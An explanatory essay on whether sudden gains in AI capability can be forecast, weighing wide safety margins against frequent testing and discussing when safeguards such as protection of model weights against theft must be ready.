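In a 2026 assessment for governments, more than 100 independent experts concluded that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will gain particular capabilities. They reported disagreement about how unpredictable sudden gains are, and left open whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. They considered scenarios for 2030 ranging from stalled progress to a sharp acceleration, found all plausible, and recommended planning for several. As an example of a sudden gain, they noted that models improved sharply at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step. A new prompt can therefore cause a sudden gain without any change in scale, and testing only when compute increases could miss it.

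Those who emphasise unpredictability want wide safety margins, tests during training and a developer that is ready to stop. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that people found the smooth metrics for emergent abilities only after the jumps had happened. It also notes that researchers took almost a year after GPT-4's release to design and carry out trials of whether the model helped people plan biological attacks. If safeguards have to wait for such evidence, the next model may come out before they are in place.

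The opposing argument is that developers don't need to forecast each ability if overall progress is smooth and they measure it often. Broad indices have been fairly predictable over a year or two, apart from the acceleration in 2024. Frequent tests also measure the actual model, whereas a safety margin based on a poor forecast may be far too wide. Wide margins delay useful products and may give an advantage to less careful competitors. CSET describes forecasting competitions in which researchers in 2021 greatly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks a year later, but predicted much more accurately the following year.

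Some policymakers have overstated the evidence that capabilities improve smoothly with scale. According to CSET, the science committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that rigorous statistical analysis had "debunked" the original paper on emergent abilities. The 2023 experiments showed that some jumps depend on the metric, but not that a government or a company could have predicted those jumps, let alone that it could predict dangerous ones.

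How early a developer must prepare a safeguard depends on how quickly it can take effect and whether a late response can repair the harm. A developer that has already built filters can block certain requests or limit access to a finished model within days, so frequent testing before each release may be enough for these measures. But a thief who steals model weights can keep them and remove any safeguards that training added. Protection against theft therefore has to be ready before the model becomes dangerous, which may be partway through training. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed a sufficiently dangerous model's training to continue once the required security was in place, even if the safeguards for releasing it were not.
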